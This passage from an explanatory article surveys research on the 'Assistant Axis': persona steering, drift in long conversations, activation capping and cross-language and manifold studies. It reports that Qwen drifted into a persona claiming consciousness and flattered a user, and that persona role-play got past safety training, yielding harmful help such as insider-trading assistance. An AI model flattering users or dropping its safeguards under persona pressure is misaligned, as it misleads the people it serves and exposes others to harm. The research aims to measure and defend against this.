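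However, asking for a name can make a gradual change look like a switch, because the answer can't be partly Qwen and partly Alex Carter. The judge also had to put each reply in a single category. When Gemma played a psychologist without steering, it told the user to call it Dr. Lex but added that, as an AI, it had no real name. This reply seems to lie between a plain language model and a human psychologist, but a judge following the rules would label it "assistant". The judge could label a reply "ambiguous" if it both claimed and denied being an AI. If characters blend into one another, that label should become more common at medium steering strengths.

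The mystical voice seems to be more of a style than a separate character, because the steered replies stayed in the role given by the prompt. Gemma's steered judge said "I am the gavel", while its statistician spoke of the bitter taste of a Type II error (missing a real effect). If steering had switched the model to one mystical persona, that persona would have had less reason to mention statistics. The replies suggest that role and style can vary separately.

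### Does a model stay where it is?

Models can also move along the axis without steering, which the researchers call persona drift. They had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each subject. All the tested models stayed near the Assistant's end when the subject was coding or writing. They moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI.

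The average position changed gradually, but averages can hide jumps, so single conversations are more informative. In one, a user kept insisting that Qwen was more than a pattern matcher. Qwen was cautious at first but eventually told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". Qwen's position on the axis fell as the conversation escalated, which suggests that it passed through intermediate states.

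The researchers then tried to predict each reply's position from the user's latest message alone. The messages explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position (measured by R²), but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that a model's position depends mainly on the latest message and not on its previous position.

This is some evidence against the sticky regions that Beckmann and Butlin propose. If technical questions always put a model at 8 on the axis and emotional confessions always put it at 3, then one technical question after ten confessions would bring it straight back to 8. In a sticky region, the same question should move it only part of the way, or not at all.

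But the latest message also contains information about the rest of the conversation, as the researchers acknowledge. A user who has spent ten turns persuading a model that it is conscious will probably write an eleventh message on the same subject. That message would predict the model's position even if the model were stuck in a persona. A better test would be to send the same message to a model after different conversations and compare the model's resulting positions.

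One conversation came close to this. A user told Qwen to act as an information broker who helps with insider trading, and its position moved away from the Assistant. Questions about the broker's background moved it further. Requests for explanations moved it back, eventually into the Assistant's usual range. Qwen then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns, although it had consistently answered the user's earlier unethical requests.

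The researchers call this an "Assistant attractor". Qwen's slow return suggests that earlier turns still had some influence, but its position could have followed the user's requests without any attractor. To show that there is an attractor, they would have to send neutral messages and see whether the model returns to the Assistant by itself.

A position on the axis may not always describe the model's own character. Beckmann and Butlin replayed the conversation in which Qwen became Aura, the persona that claims to be conscious, and kept the model's activations near the Assistant end of the axis only while it was writing. While it was reading the user's messages, its positions on the axis were nearly the same as in the original conversation. They conclude that the axis helps represent the user during the user's turns. Since the model's replies usually share the user's subject and tone, some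 of the drift may reflect what the conversation is about rather than a change in the model's character.

### Angels, demons and activation capping

Two characters can be similarly far from the Assistant and have little else in common. The researchers had Qwen play each of the 275 roles for one turn, then asked it harmful questions, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. An angel and a demon were at similar distances from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. Across the three models, the correlation between position on the axis and the rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52 in size, so position accounts for only 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate.

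So even if positions along the Assistant Axis were continuous, character might not be. A model's character could change from an angel to a demon without moving along the axis, and that change could be gradual or sudden.

The axis is still useful for control. In activation capping, a developer sets a minimum position τ on the axis and raises any activation that falls below it:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

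Here v is a unit vector along the axis. If v is (0.6, 0.8) and τ is 2, for example, the activation (3, 1) has a projection of 2.6 and doesn't change. The activation (1, 0.5) has a projection of 1, so capping moves it to (1.6, 1.3), which has a projection of 2. Unlike ordinary steering, capping doesn't change the activations while the model is behaving like the Assistant. Capping at several neighbouring layers reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on requests that used a persona to get around safety training, without lowering scores on tests of general ability.

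The success of capping doesn't show that the Assistant's region has a natural edge, because the researchers chose τ by comparing four percentiles of the positions of 912,000 replies and keeping the one that best balanced safety and ability. A histogram of those positions would be a good way to look for a gap, because it would show individual replies and not just each role's average.

### The Assistant in 31 languages

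If a model has one fixed Assistant persona, we might expect that persona to be the same in every language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) tested this in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* by extracting the Assistant Axis from Qwen3-32B separately in 31 languages. They used 30 roles and 50 questions, which another model translated from English.

The axes differed considerably. Their cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish and averaged 0.743. Two separate extractions in English had a similarity of 0.969, and two in Swahili had a similarity of 0.886, so random variation is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

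The similarity was higher for languages with more text online, measured by each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It averaged 0.846 for languages with a large share, 0.777 for a medium share and 0.577 for a small share. The axis was also shorter in languages with less text, so the Assistant was less distinct from the other characters.

Chinese was an exception. It has one of the largest shares of web pages, but its axis was the longest and had a similarity of only 0.621 to the English axis. Yoo and colleagues suggest that Qwen's Chinese Assistant may be partly defined by following rules, since Qwen models avoid politically sensitive topics in Chinese.

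These results are hard to reconcile with an Assistant that is identical in every language, and apart from Chinese, the differences seem to be of degree. But the axis also depends on the characters researchers compare the Assistant with, and Qwen fully took on its role in 82% of replies in the languages with the most text but only 38% in those with the least. Yoo and colleagues averaged only the fully role-playing replies, and they found the same trend in the ordinary Assistant alone. Still, activations also carry information about the language itself, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with character.

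Yoo and colleagues steered the model away from the Assistant in nine languages while giving it harmful requests. Steering along a language's own axis produced harmful help only 2.1 percentage points more often than steering along the English axis. The choice of language matters more for capping, because a threshold set in English would also change the ordinary Assistant's activations in all 30 other languages.

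### Looking for clusters and gaps

No published study seems to have formally tested for gaps between the personas in one model. The closest is *PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026), which recorded activations for about 2,000 personas in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. About 1,500 were everyday characters, such as a paediatrician who avoids conflict, and 500 came from literature. Each persona answered 40 questions, and the researchers averaged its activations into one vector.

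One proposal is that personas lie on a curved surface within activation space. If so, the straight line between two personas may pass through empty space even when a chain of other personas connects them. Suppose that characters are arranged in a ring around (0, 0). The midpoint between (1, 0) and (−1, 0) is the empty centre, but the characters around the ring still connect those two points. Ordinary steering always follows a straight line, so a gap along its path doesn't prove that there is a gap between the characters.

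Xu, Xu and Wu looked for paths along the surface by linking each persona to its nearest neighbours and finding the shortest route through the links. They then compared personas in groups of three, where the first behaved much more like one of the other two than the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the more similar persona was closer to the first in 62.1% of groups by straight-line distance and in 68.2% by distance along the links, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

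They also steered the models to ten points between two personas. For pairs where the two routes differed most, the results in Llama were as follows:

| | Straight line | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of replies at the same point | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Share of steps in which Big Five scores moved towards the target | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Closeness to recorded personas (1 is closest) | 0.41 | 0.62 |

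On the straight line, the personality scores moved in the right direction only about half the time, roughly as often as random changes would. On the curved path, they did so more often, and the replies at each point were more alike. This suggests that many distant pairs of characters have intermediate characters between them, but that adding a fixed vector is a poor way to reach them. Where the surface was nearly flat, the two methods worked about equally well.

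The similarity of replies is also weak evidence against switching. A model that alternated between two personas at an intermediate point would give less consistent replies, but we can't judge whether 0.72 is high without knowing how similar the replies are at the two ends.

The surface seems to be uneven. Professional personas, such as teachers and engineers, formed dense clusters, while fictional characters tended to be in isolated neighbourhoods that diverged from one another. The surface's curvature differed between these two groups, even when the personas compared came from equally crowded areas.

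However, a dense cluster can still have characters all around it, and the method tends to link groups across gaps. Each persona had roughly 80 to 115 neighbours, so any smaller isolated group would have links to personas outside it. Reducing the number of neighbours could show whether the network breaks into separate groups. Writing descriptions of characters that would fall between those groups could then show whether the model's individual replies fill the space.

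Conversations without a human user could provide another test. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), models talked to copies of themselves, and each model's conversations tended to end in its own region of activation space. Repeating some conversations with different random seeds led to similar regions. The study compared different models, so it doesn't show whether one model has several such regions. Researchers could start the same model as a consultant, a ghost, an angel and a demon, remove the role prompts, and let each conversation continue. If the model has a few stable personas, the conversations should end in a few separate regions, including those that began with characters in between.
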